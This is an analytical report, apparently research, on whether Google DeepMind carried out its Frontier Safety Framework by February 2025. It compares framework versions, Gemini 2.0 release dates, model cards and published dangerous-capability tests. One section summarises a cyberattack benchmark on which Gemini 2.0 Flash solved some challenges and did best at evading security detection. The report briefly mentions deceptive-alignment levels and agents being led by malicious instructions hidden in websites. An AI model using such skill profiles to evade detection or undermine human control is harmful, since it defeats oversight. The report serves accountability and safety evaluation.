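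On the day the company said it had implemented the Framework, its new text also used the future tense for defining the tests. It said "we will define a set of evaluations", almost exactly as in May 2024. The most likely explanation is that nobody updated an old sentence. The company also had new work to do, because it had merged its two biology levels into one wider CBRN level, redefined the cyber and machine learning levels, and added two levels for deceptive alignment, the risk that a model deliberately undermines human control. A threshold that suited an old level might not suit its replacement. Still, if the company had finished the tests for version 1.0, it could easily have written that it had defined them.

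### What version 2.0 took away

Version 1.0 gave two testing intervals: every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gives no interval and says it intends to test its most powerful models "regularly". It also says it will test any of these models that might show an exceptional jump in capability and, where appropriate, assess models before and during training.

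The change also affects the safety buffer. An alert is still supposed to go off if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests, but nobody outside the company knows when that round will be. Suppose a model would reach a critical level at 60 units of effective compute. The alert has to go off by 10 units if the company tests after a sixfold increase in compute, or by 5 if it waits for a twelvefold increase. Either could be correct under the new text, and the company may also adjust the threshold or test more often if progress is too fast for the buffer.

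There are good reasons to abandon the sixfold rule. It relied on effective compute, which measures the scale of training, and by early 2025 developers were getting large gains by letting models compute for longer while answering. Semafor cited the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a powerful model not covered by rules based on the size of the initial training. The sixfold rule could miss the same kind of progress, while a rule about exceptional jumps might catch it. This argument is weaker against the three-month rule, which applies regardless of where a model's ability comes from. The company could have kept that interval and added the rule about jumps.

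Google DeepMind also weakened the wording about pauses. Under version 1.0, if protections were not ready when an alert came, the company "would" pause deployment or development or adopt additional protocols. Under version 2.0, the response plan "may" include a pause. The company also removed the stated purpose of keeping models from reaching a critical level without appropriate security. It now describes the security levels as recommendations that it may adjust, for instance if it decides that the benefits of openly releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

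The new introduction adds a broader condition, that Google DeepMind's adoption of the Framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Version 1.0 had no such condition. The company argues that some mitigations do little good unless everyone applies them. If five laboratories have models that can automate AI research and four of them guard the weights perfectly, a thief will target the fifth. The argument is reasonable for that sort of security, and the company makes it most strongly for the highest machine learning level. It is weaker for testing, because a laboratory that tests its own model learns what that model can do, whatever its competitors do. Yet the condition as written covers "the protocols described in this Framework", which include the tests.

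This condition does not contradict the claim that the company had implemented the Framework, since it could have implemented the tests already while reserving the right to hold back on expensive protections. But the condition makes any future failure harder to establish, because the company could say it was waiting for others and still be following the text. Version 2.0 also has no implementation date, so the new safety case procedure and the monitoring for deceptive alignment have no target like the one set in May 2024.

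Stein-Perlman described the new version as a plan to run tests and make a safety case, with security levels recommended in advance for some capabilities, and called it "not very commitment-y". He liked the material on deceptive alignment. As examples of weak language, he quoted the sentences about testing regularly, assessing a model after an alert, adjusting the security levels and sharing information with governments. He said the deployment section was possibly firmer, and it is, since the company writes there that the procedure "will be applied" and that general availability comes "only after" the governance body has found the safety case adequate.

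*DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* criticized version 1.0 partly because no test result led to any particular safety measure. Version 2.0 partly addresses this, at least for models that reach a critical level. The complaint about commitments still applies, and it applies more strongly than before to testing.

In notes from about the same time, Stein-Perlman also gave his rough impression that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were close to testing well for dangerous capabilities, but that no company was prepared on security or even trying to be. He was an outsider and did not argue for these views in the notes, but they match Google DeepMind's own statements, which are firmest on evaluation and contain little about readiness to protect a dangerous model.

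### Two explanations for the revision

Google DeepMind says it implemented the Framework, learned from doing so, and revised the text. A more suspicious explanation is that parts of version 1.0 were unfinished as the target date approached, and the company replaced the text to avoid being measured against the original.

Earlier statements support the company's account. Dragan and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that they expected the Framework to evolve "as we learn from its implementation". Under "Future work", Google DeepMind had promised plans matching protections to capability levels, and had named misaligned AI and chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as possible additions. All of these appear in version 2.0. That version also requires a safety case for every misuse level, and the company had no need to add this requirement or the new risks if it wanted an easier standard. It continued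 to revise the Framework, publishing version 3.0 in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and version 3.1 in April 2026.

The release date also has an innocent explanation. Semafor noted that an international AI summit was due to open in Paris the following week, and Stein-Perlman expected many more companies to publish such policies within days. Google DeepMind was also under little pressure over its target, which was only an aim and which hardly anyone was asking about. The company could have admitted to being a few months late without much harm to itself.

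The suspicious explanation fits the deletions better. The testing intervals were the easiest part of version 1.0 to check, and the company removed them in the month when a model in continuous development since May 2024 would have been due for its third round of tests. Footnotes in version 2.0 explain the other large deletions. One gives the reason for dropping the deployment levels, and another says that the new section on misalignment covers most of the advanced risk from the old autonomy level. Neither the document nor the blog post explains why the company removed the intervals, and the post leaves the change out of its list of key updates. Lue's remarks about new kinds of models suggest a possible reason, but he did not connect them to the testing schedule.

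That silence is weak evidence of a bad motive. Staff may have thought the change too technical to mention, or they may have found effective compute awkward to calculate and been happy to stop. Both explanations could be partly true, since a team could learn that a fixed schedule was impractical by failing to keep to it, then drop it for good reasons and with some relief.

Overall, the company's account explains more of the changes, and most of the additions are hard to explain as an attempt to escape a deadline. It is unclear which explanation fits the change to the testing intervals, and the records that would settle this are held inside the company. The most useful record would be a dated list of test rounds between May 2024 and February 2025. If staff tested on schedule and then dropped the schedule because the extra rounds taught them little, they learned from implementation. Escaping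 a deadline becomes a much more likely explanation if they missed rounds before changing the rule.

Drafts of version 2.0 would also help, because they would show when the intervals disappeared and what reasons people gave at the time. Some outsiders may know part of this, since Google DeepMind thanks METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, the UK AI Safety Institute and several other organisations for their input on the new version. Giving that input doesn't mean they checked whether the company followed the old one. A third useful record would be the alert thresholds for the original seven capability levels, with proof that staff had fixed them before seeing Gemini 2.0's results. With those, Google DeepMind could show that it was running version 1.0 as written, whatever it thought of the text by the time it replaced it.

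## What the Gemini 2.0 releases documented

The documents released with Gemini 2.0 are the obvious place to look for a dated list of test rounds, because it was the only model family the company named when it said it had implemented the Framework. Google released the family in stages from December 2024 to February 2025 and published almost nothing about dangerous-capability tests during that period. In April 2025 it published a model card for the main model, confirming that staff had run tests under the Framework but giving no results.

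### The releases around 4 February

According to Google's changelog for the Gemini API, the service outside developers use to access its models, the largest round of Gemini 2.0 releases came one day after the implementation claim.

| Date | Model | Status for developers | Distance from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | 2.0 Flash | Experimental | 55 days before |
| 19 December 2024 | 2.0 Flash Thinking | Experimental | 47 days before |
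| 21 January 2025 | 2.0 Flash Thinking, new version | Experimental | 14 days before |
| 5 February 2025 | 2.0 Flash | General availability | 1 day after |
| 5 February 2025 | 2.0 Pro | Experimental | 1 day after |
| 5 February 2025 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | Public preview | 1 day after |
| 25 February 2025 | 2.0 Flash-Lite | General availability | 21 days after |

Flash was the fast, everyday model, and Flash-Lite was a cheaper one. Flash Thinking used more computation to reason before it answered. Pro was the best of the four at coding.

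Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the family in December in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, calling it Google's "most capable model yet". Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief executive and chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, wrote most of the post. They promised that general availability would follow in January, but Flash came a few days late. They also said Google had been sharing early versions of Gemini 2.0 for the previous month, probably referring to two experimental models that the log lists on 14 and 21 November without a version number. If so, outsiders had some form of Gemini 2.0 almost twelve weeks before the company said it had implemented the Framework.

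No Gemini 2.0 model was generally available to developers on 4 February. But Google (2025) said in its announcement of the February releases that it had given all Gemini app users an updated Flash the week before, so the model was already in wide use.

These dates matter because version 1.0's limits on releasing a dangerous model covered experimental releases, while version 2.0's cover only general availability. Staff had to finish their tests by 11 December to inform the first release decision, or by mid-November if the early versions count. If they had finished testing Flash on 1 February, they would have been in time for general availability but more than seven weeks late for the first public release.

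The log is also relevant to version 1.0's rule that a round of tests is due after every three months of fine-tuning. The rule applied only if Google was fine-tuning its models continuously, and it seems to have been. After Gemini 1.5 Pro became generally available on 23 May 2024, new Gemini versions appeared in August, September, October, November, December and January, with a longest gap of ten weeks. The releases cover several models, so they don't prove that Google kept training any single one throughout, but they make it hard to argue that fine-tuning had stopped. Google gave no test date for any of the releases.

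### What Google wrote at the launches

In the December post, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu described "extensive risk assessments" and wrote that they had worked with the Responsibility and Safety Committee, a longstanding internal review group, to identify risks. Their examples of safety work included using Gemini to generate tests automatically and protecting a web-browsing agent from malicious instructions hidden in websites. They did not mention the Framework, critical capability levels, or tests of whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

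The announcement of 5 February also has a section on responsibility and safety, where Google said it had trained the models partly on Gemini's critiques of its own answers and used automated attacks to look for security weaknesses. Google again left out the Framework, although Google DeepMind had said the day before that it used the Framework to evaluate these models. *Gemini 2.0* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), a post for developers published the same day, covered features, performance and prices.

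These omissions are only weak evidence that anything was missing. Launch posts are largely marketing, and product staff may not have known what the safety team published on 4 February. Still, none of the three launch posts disclosed whether Google had tested Gemini 2.0 Flash under the Framework. The only public statement on the matter was the implementation claim.

### The model card of April 2025

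Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is dated 15 April, almost ten weeks after general availability and about four months after the experimental release. It is six pages long. Google wrote there that teams had evaluated and attacked the Gemini 2.0 models "prior to release", and listed six kinds of activity:

- automated tests during and after training
- attacks by human specialists
- automated attacks
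- assurance evaluations, which people outside the development team carry out to inform release decisions
- evaluations under the Frontier Safety Framework
- reviews by the Responsibility and Safety Council, the body that the December post called a committee

The entry on the Framework is one line with a link. Google didn't name the tests, the dangerous capabilities they covered, the alert thresholds or the dates. It also didn't say whether the model had set off an alert.

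Google disclosed more about ordinary safety, publishing the results of five automated tests that compared Flash with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Flash broke the safety policies 1 percentage point less often in text and 1.5 points more often when the input was an image. Its refusals had a somewhat better tone. Google named over-refusal and tone as the main safety limitations, and gave the example that the model may decline to answer "Do I sound Italian?" Nothing in the card showed whether the model could help someone break into a computer network.

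The card links to version 2.0 of the Framework, which was published a day before the model became generally available. Any testing before release therefore took place before version 2.0 was published or during that day. Most likely, staff tested under version 1.0, perhaps with drafts of the new text in mind, and whoever wrote the card linked to the current version. But the two versions have different capability levels, and a reader of the card cannot tell which set the staff used.

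According to the model card, the council reviewed early assessments of the model's new capabilities and gave guidance during development. It then looked at data from the assurance evaluations and "made release decisions". Google listed the Framework evaluations separately from the assurance evaluations and did not say that the council saw the Framework results. It would be strange if the council had not seen them, and the wording may just be imprecise. But an alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop a release, and the card does not establish that an alert would have done so.

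The card therefore adds a little to the February claim, which covered only the company's processes. In April, Google said that staff had run Framework evaluations on this family before release. That is probably true, because it would have been reckless to say so in a formal document if nobody had run any, but it would also be true if staff had tested only one model in one field.

The card gives only a faint hint about whether the model triggered any alerts. Google would hardly have called tone a main safety limitation if the model had been close to enabling attacks on critical infrastructure. But an alert is supposed to go off well before that point, and staff might not have considered an early alert a limitation worth listing.

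Google probably had most of this information long before April. The card's benchmark table still labels Flash-Lite a public preview, although Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite* dates its general availability to 25 February, so Google presumably drew up the table for the February launch. According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, staff write an internal model card for each approved version once the safety reviews are complete. If they still did so in 2025, a fuller record of Flash existed by early February, and Google chose what to publish from it.

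### Which models got a card

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists cards for two Gemini 2.0 models, Flash and Flash-Lite. The Flash-Lite card is dated 10 April 2025, about six weeks after the model became generally available, but the index gives the latest update date for revised cards, so the card may have first appeared earlier. Flash Thinking and 2.0 Pro have no separate cards. A footnote, presumably meant to explain why 2.0 Pro has no card, states that Google released it "as an experimental model only".

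Releasing a model as experimental reduces some risks. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick said that Flash got higher rate limits when it became generally available, so an experimental model is harder to misuse on a large scale. Google can also withdraw it without breaking anyone's product. But developers and subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the app, could use 2.0 Pro from the first day, and the experimental label would not deter someone seeking help with a cyberattack. Google scheduled the model's shutdown for 9 December 2025, ten months after its release.

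Google published model cards for the two models it sold on speed and price, but not for Pro or Flash Thinking, where the information would have been most useful. Version 1.0 of the framework focused on Google's most capable models, which in February 2025 were Pro and probably Flash Thinking. Google described Pro as better at coding than any model it had released before, an ability that matters for both cyberattacks and AI research.

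### The reports Google promised

On the first page of the Flash model card, Google promised to publish a detailed technical report once for each model family and reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences".

The only technical report to cover Gemini 2.0 was the one on its successor. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, introduces a "Gemini 2.X" family made up of 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. The team used performance data from 16 June, so it finished the report more than four months after 2.0 Flash became generally available. The team wrote that it had tested 2.5 Pro for critical capabilities and that the model reached none of the levels. The introduction has no equivalent statement about any Gemini 2.0 model and does not include 2.0 Pro in the family.

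Whether Google kept its first promise depends on what counts as a family. The Flash card used the phrase "the 2.0 family", and by that wording Gemini 2.0 was due its own report. By the summer, Google had redefined the family so that one report could cover both Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. This was a sensible way to save work, since Google had already released an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, four weeks after Flash-Lite became generally available. It also meant that the documentation of Gemini 2.0 arrived when its most advanced users were moving to another model.

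Google does not appear to have kept the second promise for Gemini 2.0. No separate report on the family's dangerous-capability evaluations seems to exist, although Google researchers did publish a paper on cyberattack tests of a Gemini 2.0 model. Google published such reports for later models. Its *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers readers to a Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, which was released in November 2025.

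### Google's explanation for the delays

Journalists began asking about missing documents in the spring of 2025, mainly because of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune on 9 April, reported that Google had released that model in late March without a report. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told the journalists a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information and model cards were "forthcoming". The card for Flash-Lite is dated the day after the article, and the card for Flash followed five days later. Press attention may have sped up their publication, though the spokesperson's remark suggests that staff were already preparing some cards.

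Google also disputed the criticism. In a later article, Fortune quoted a spokesperson who called it "inaccurate" to suggest that Google had reneged on its commitments. The company said that a more detailed technical report would follow once it made a final version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro family fully available.

This explanation has some merit for an experimental model, because the company may change the model before its final release and a detailed report could be out of date within weeks. It is much weaker for Gemini 2.0. Flash had been generally available since 5 February and Flash-Lite since 25 February, so under the same rule their report was due by the end of February. Only 2.0 Pro was still experimental, and it never had a final version, so if Google was waiting for that, the report might never have been published.

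When a report comes out after general availability, customers have already built the model into their products. The report can still help researchers who study the company's methods, but it is too late to inform the decision whether to release the model.

### What Google had disclosed about Gemini 1.5

Google had done better a year earlier. Dataconomy (2025) reported a complaint by Thomas Woodside, one of Google's outside critics, that the company had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Those results, for Gemini 1.5, came four months after the announcement but within six weeks of 23 May 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro became generally available. The card Google published ten weeks after Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available contained no such results.

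Google named four areas of Gemini 1.5 testing in its progress report of February 2025, but only self-proliferation and offensive cybersecurity correspond to fields in version 1.0 of the Framework. Even this fuller disclosure therefore fell some way short of a complete record under the Framework, which is unsurprising because staff had begun the tests before Google published the Framework.

Google published some dangerous-capability results in 2024 for models that preceded Gemini 2.0, and did so again for Gemini 2.5. This weakens one possible excuse, that such results are too sensitive to publish.

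Google's defenders could argue that new results for Flash would have revealed little, because it was hardly stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model already tested. The benchmarks in the Flash card partly support this. Flash scored 60.1% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, against 59.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 34.5% against 34.2% on a code generation test. It was clearly better at mathematics, with 63.5% against 52.0% on one set of competition problems, and clearly worse at handling very long inputs. If Gemini 1.5 Pro was far from every critical capability level, Flash probably was too.

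That reasoning doesn't extend to Flash Thinking or Pro. *Gemini 2.5* reports that extra reasoning time significantly raises accuracy in mathematics, coding and science, and Flash Thinking was the company's first model to use it. Tom Lue had told Semafor that such models were one reason safety tests had to evolve. The company had therefore recognized that old results were a poor guide to such models, but it published no model card for Flash Thinking.

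### Testing and publishing are separate duties

Under Version 1.0, Google DeepMind was to test its models but did not have to publish the results, which was one of Stein-Perlman's complaints in May 2024. The company could have implemented the testing part of the Framework in full by testing every model on schedule and keeping the results private. The missing reports on Gemini 2.0 therefore do not show that Google DeepMind missed its target.

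Google had promised to publish, but it had done so elsewhere. Nolan and Kahn list three such promises:

- In July 2023, at the White House, Google and other developers pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them.
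- In October 2023, Google was among the companies that committed to follow the G7's voluntary code of conduct, which includes public reporting of what advanced AI systems can do, their limits and their appropriate uses.
- In May 2024, the month in which the Framework appeared, Google promised at a summit in Seoul to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

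It is debatable whether the White House pledge covered Gemini 2.0 Flash. If "the state of the art at the time" means the best models of July 2023, Flash almost certainly exceeded it. If it means the best models at each release, a fast, inexpensive model like Flash might not qualify, and Pro would be more likely to. The Seoul promise is more relevant here because it concerns whether a company shows the public that it is carrying out its evaluations. The public does learn something about implementation from one line in a model card, but someone reading the promise in 2024 would surely have expected more.

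Testing a model and publishing the results are separate duties, but Google's failure to publish any results for Gemini 2.0 makes it slightly more likely that they were incomplete. Google was criticized for several weeks in April and could easily have answered its critics with a complete set of reassuring results, if it had them. This is only weak evidence, because a company busy launching a new model may leave reports unwritten for reasons unrelated to their content.

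Secrecy could justify some of the gaps. Published test questions can leak into training data, and Google said in the Flash card that it withholds the questions used in assurance evaluations even from the team building the model. Details of how a model failed at a dangerous task might also help someone work around the failure. Neither concern applies to the date of a test or to a statement that the model set off no alert.

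In the Gemini 3 Flash model card, Google needed only three sentences to identify Gemini 3 Pro as the model it had tested, report that Pro had reached no critical capability level, and explain that it could rely on the same results for the weaker Flash model. Practice had changed by then, but Google could have written similar sentences just as easily in February 2025, provided that its tests of Gemini 2.0 were complete.

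## Published research as evidence that the tests existed

Google DeepMind's researchers published far more about dangerous-capability tests than Google's product teams did. The model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash has one line on the Framework, while a research paper from the same spring describes 50 hacking challenges and how an experimental version of the model did on them. Papers like this are good evidence that a test existed and that somebody ran it, but weaker evidence that the company relied on it, because researchers can build a benchmark that never becomes part of a release procedure.

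### The research behind version 1.0

Two months before version 1.0 came out, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which presented the suite of tests that Dragan and colleagues mentioned in their blog post. The tests concentrated on autonomous agents, which are language models that use tools and act over many steps instead of answering a single question. The two methods that could help with the safety buffer also come from this paper: expert forecasts, and estimates of how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails.

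Such estimates are useful because a pass-or-fail score can hide progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company hopes to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Shah's team prefers tests that capture gradual improvement, and cites Phuong's team for dividing agent tasks into milestones.

Suppose a hacking task has five steps, and a model has a 40% chance of completing each step once it has finished the one before. It completes the whole task about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so 20 attempts would probably show no success at all. If a later model has an 80% chance at each step, it completes the task about 33% of the time. Testers who record only complete successes would think the first model harmless and the second alarming. If they record every step, they can see that the first model already had half the second model's success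 rate at each step. An alert threshold based only on finished tasks could therefore easily be reached too late.

Dragan and colleagues wrote that these methods "could form a future 'early warning system'", so they evidently didn't think the company had one yet. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind also listed future work, including forecasting when models would reach the critical capability levels. Phuong's team had built tests and worked out some methods, but the company still had to connect them to the seven levels and choose which results would trigger a response.

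The company was already using the phrase "early warning" in a looser sense. *Gemini*, the technical report on the first Gemini models, describes its dangerous-capability tests as an early warning system because they highlight areas where the company should invest in safety. In its cyber tests, models with access to a command line attempted capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a hacker proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. The strongest models solved various entry-level challenges, but all of them struggled when a challenge required long exploration and planning. Such a result can guide the next year's research budget even if nobody has agreed on a score that would require action.

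### The cyberattack benchmark

The most detailed evidence from around the target date concerns hacking. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They picked seven typical forms of attack, such as phishing and malware, and divided each into stages, from studying the target to achieving the final aim. Then they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that required the most time, effort or expertise from human attackers.

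The researchers looked for steps in an attack that AI could make much easier. Finding a previously unknown software flaw, for example, can take specialists months. A model that did much of this work would open such attacks to people who could never have carried them out before, while speeding up an already easy step would change much less.

Outside organisations helped the team write 50 new challenges aimed at the bottlenecks. The team avoided public challenges because their answers might have been in a model's training data. In some challenges, the model had to find and exploit a flaw in a single program or machine. In others, it had to complete an operation without alerting security software, or move through a simulated network of several machines. In each attempt, a control program gave the model the instructions, ran the command it proposed and returned the output, repeating this cycle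 until the model solved the challenge or the attempt ended.

The team ran Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental through 1,270 attempts, an average of about 25 per challenge, and 16% of them succeeded. The model solved 12 of the 50 challenges:

| Difficulty | Challenges | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman (trivial) | 2 | 2 |
| Easy | 8 | 6 |
| Medium | 28 | 4 |
| Hard | 12 | 0 |

The model did best at operational security, or avoiding detection, where it solved 40% of the challenges. It solved 30% of those on malware development, 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. Many failures came from small errors, such as a wrong command option or a nonexistent parameter, which became more likely as the task got longer. The model also tended to fall back on generic attacks or get stuck trying slight variations of the same idea.

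Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor significantly assist with high-impact ones. This conclusion comes close to placing the model below both cyber levels in version 1.0, but they never mention a critical capability level or a pass condition. They bring in the Framework only when discussing safeguards, where they follow version 2.0's safety case procedure.

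Because the model worked alone, the benchmark also fits the level about automating attacks better than the level about helping amateurs. A model that can't finish an attack by itself might still guide someone who can run the commands and correct its mistakes. The ideal way to measure that help would be to give amateurs a difficult task and compare those who have the model with those who don't. Shah and colleagues call these human uplift trials and consider them most useful when other tests don't make clear how helpful a model would be.

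### Was the benchmark ready in time?

The paper came out in March 2025, and Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) announced it on the company's blog on 2 April in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*. Both dates are after 4 February, when the company said it had implemented the Framework, but the work must have begun well before publication, since analysing thousands of incidents, commissioning 50 challenges and running more than a thousand attempts probably took months. The team also tested the experimental version of Flash, which Google replaced with a generally available version on 5 February. That suggests at least some of the testing took place around the target date, though the team could have kept using the older version for convenience.

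Flynn and colleagues said the results came from their "initial evaluations" with the benchmark. If so, the company had not used the benchmark on Gemini 1.5, and any cyber tests it ran during the 2024 pilot were different, most likely capture-the-flag challenges like those in the earlier research.

Rodriguez and colleagues criticized capture-the-flag exercises because they usually give the model one machine or a few targets, while a real company may have hundreds or thousands of connected machines. They wrote that this limits how accurately the tests measure a model's ability to attack, and they included Google DeepMind's own 2024 tests among their examples of the method. Flynn and colleagues added that existing evaluations often overlook how attackers keep long-term access to a system and how they hide, which was the skill at which Gemini 2.0 Flash did best.

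The older tests could still be useful despite this criticism. Easy tests can rule out a danger while models are weak, because a model that can't break into one machine is unlikely to take over a network of them. The tests become less reliable as models improve, and the company deserves some credit for replacing them before that happened. Given the timing, either the new benchmark was ready just in time to inform the release of Gemini 2.0, or staff made the decision using tests whose limits their colleagues were about to publish.

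Flash was also an odd choice if the aim was to measure what Google's most capable models could do, because Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash Thinking were probably stronger. Google may have tested both on the same challenges, but Rodriguez and colleagues report results only for Flash.

### A score without a threshold

A score of 12 out of 50 can't by itself show how far the model was from an alert, because the alert threshold depends on how much models improve between tests. Suppose a model would reach the cyber autonomy level at about 35 solved challenges. If models gain 5 solved challenges between tests, the threshold can be set at 30. If they gain 20, it has to be set at 15, and a model that solves 12 is close to triggering the alert.

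To choose between those thresholds, the company would need to know how quickly scores rise. A single model's result can't show a trend, but running the same challenges on several models of known scale could. The kinds of mistakes Flash made are a reason for caution. A model that fails because it mistypes commands may improve quickly with slightly better training or a syntax checker, while one that can't think of a new approach would probably take longer to improve. Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* that the next family of models was significantly better at some cyber tasks.

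The published figures also leave some doubt about the score. Rodriguez and colleagues counted no hard challenge as solved, but their list of successes includes one rated hard, which involved searching for a file while avoiding security software that the model couldn't inspect. It had a 10% success rate. The percentages for the four groups of skills also imply 10 or 11 solved challenges, not 12, if each challenge belongs to only one group. These discrepancies don't affect their conclusion that the model was weak. But if the alert threshold had been a single hard challenge, whether the model reached it would depend on whether that 10% counted as a success, so a company that uses a test to trigger alerts has to define success more carefully than it would for a research paper.

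The team ran the model with default settings, so a determined attacker might have got more out of it. Shah and colleagues mention that two other researchers improved a model's results on a public hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques such as letting it use tools and reason step by step. Flash could already run commands in the new tests, so a gain that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could have let it solve several of the medium challenges it failed. Shah and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much effort testers should put into getting the most out of a model, though they think it would probably be too cautious to put in more than any likely attacker would.

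### Autonomy, biology and machine learning research

The public evidence for the other three fields appears thinner, though autonomy is the best covered of them. Google tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra for self-proliferation, and later said it had done the same for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These tests match autonomy level 1 well, since both concern a model that spreads copies of itself. Phuong's team also emphasised autonomous agents. Google therefore had relevant tests from the start, but still had to set a threshold and keep testing new models.

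For biology, testers put 50 adversarial questions to the first Gemini models and had people assess the answers. They did the same for radiological and nuclear risks, and used more than 360 closed-ended questions about chemical hazards. They judged the models unlikely to give information that would lead to catastrophic harm. In version 1.0 of the Framework, Google DeepMind said it was already running evaluations for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which the Framework did not yet cover.

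A test of fifty questions can show whether a model readily gives an amateur information that is hard to find. It is poorly suited to the second biology level, which concerns helping a specialist develop something new. An expert with a doctorate already knows most of what a question-and-answer test covers, and would benefit more from help planning experiments and interpreting results.

The evidence that tests existed in early 2025 is weakest for machine learning research. Google included tests in this field when it reported on Gemini 2.5 that summer, so staff were presumably preparing them in the spring or earlier, but that doesn't show they were ready in February. The research Dragan and colleagues described in May 2024 was mainly about agents in general.

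| Field in version 1.0 | Published test | Date | Gemini model | Pass condition published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Self-proliferation tests in the first Gemini report | 2023, later revised | 1.0 Pro and Ultra | None for the critical capability level, which the company set later |
| Biosecurity | 50 adversarial questions, with people assessing the answers | 2023, later revised | 1.0 models | None for the critical capability levels, which the company set later |
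| Cybersecurity | 50 new challenges across the stages of an attack | March 2025 | 2.0 Flash experimental | No |
| Machine learning R&D | Research tasks, compared with human experts' solutions | Summer 2025 | 2.5 Pro | Not in the summary of results |

Only the cyber row includes a Gemini 2.0 model. Version 1.0 didn't require Google to publish anything, so it may have run tests in the other fields too, but for those fields the only support for the February 2025 claim is the company's word.

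### From a research paper to a working procedure

The research and the Framework were probably closely connected. Allan Dafoe helped lead the work on version 1.0 and co-wrote both the cyber paper and the blog post that set the target. Google DeepMind thanked Phuong and several of her co-authors in version 1.0. If the people who write a company's safety policy work alongside the people who build its tests, it would be strange for the company to ignore those tests and use worse ones.

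Shah and colleagues come closest to saying that alert thresholds existed. They write that the company carries out its misuse strategy through the Framework, and that "we define capability thresholds" and map them to a "concrete, measurable score". That is the right structure for an early warning evaluation, but they don't give a score for any field, and they present their whole approach as exploratory. When they explain safety buffers and pass conditions in more detail, they call these "present practice" and cite Anthropic for the use of effective compute. "Present practice" could therefore mean the industry's practice, Google DeepMind's, or both.

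The papers provide even less evidence about the testing schedule. Researchers usually write up a test once, when it is new. If staff had repeated the same tests every three months throughout 2024 and found nothing alarming, they would have had nothing new to publish after the first round. The lack of papers about later rounds is therefore hardly evidence that staff missed any, but one paper about one model can't show that they kept to the schedule either.

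Papers may also make a company's tests look better than they are, because a team is more likely to publish a benchmark with 50 original challenges than a spreadsheet of questions put together before a launch. Google DeepMind's current web page about the Framework directs readers to its safety reports for the "full results" of its evaluations. These reports are a better place to record thresholds and release decisions than a research paper, which has to interest other researchers.

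### Reasons to keep biology tests secret

A defender of the company could reply that the lack of published biology papers is a sign of responsible behaviour. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon lists the steps that matter and gives the correct way to do them in its answer key. Publishing it would help the people it is meant to guard against. Even a detailed table of results could be harmful, since it would show anyone looking for that kind of help which parts of the work the model does well.

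Biology tests are also hard to build. Shah and colleagues explain that a developer can't let an amateur try to make a weapon with a model's help, so it has to use substitutes, such as a multiple-choice test about how to synthesise a pathogen. Before setting a threshold, it must decide which weapons count and how much help is "meaningful", which they say takes an enormous amount of work. A company could easily have had useful biology tests in early 2025 and still been unsure what score should trigger an alert.

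These are strong reasons to withhold the questions and answers, and perhaps the detailed scores, but not the basic facts about a test. Google had already published the number of questions and the general result for the first Gemini models without giving anyone instructions they could misuse. The cyber team similarly described each of its challenges in one line and published the success rates.

Biosecurity concerns also can't explain the missing test results for machine learning research. Publishing a test of whether a model can speed up an AI experiment might reveal commercially sensitive methods, but it wouldn't teach anyone to make a weapon, and the company reported such results for Gemini 2.5 a few months later.

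## What later reports show about early 2025

The Gemini 2.5 results appear to be the first Google published from testing a named model against its critical capability levels. They came out at least ten weeks after the company said it had implemented the Framework, so they are direct evidence only about the spring of 2025. But staff compared Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 in several places, and some of those comparisons make sense only if somebody had tested Gemini 2.0 earlier.

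### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025, without a model card. On 3 April, TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) reported that Google considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish a card later. Critics told Nolan and Kahn that Google was breaking its transparency promises. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute said nobody would put a car or a plane on the market and look into its safety afterwards.

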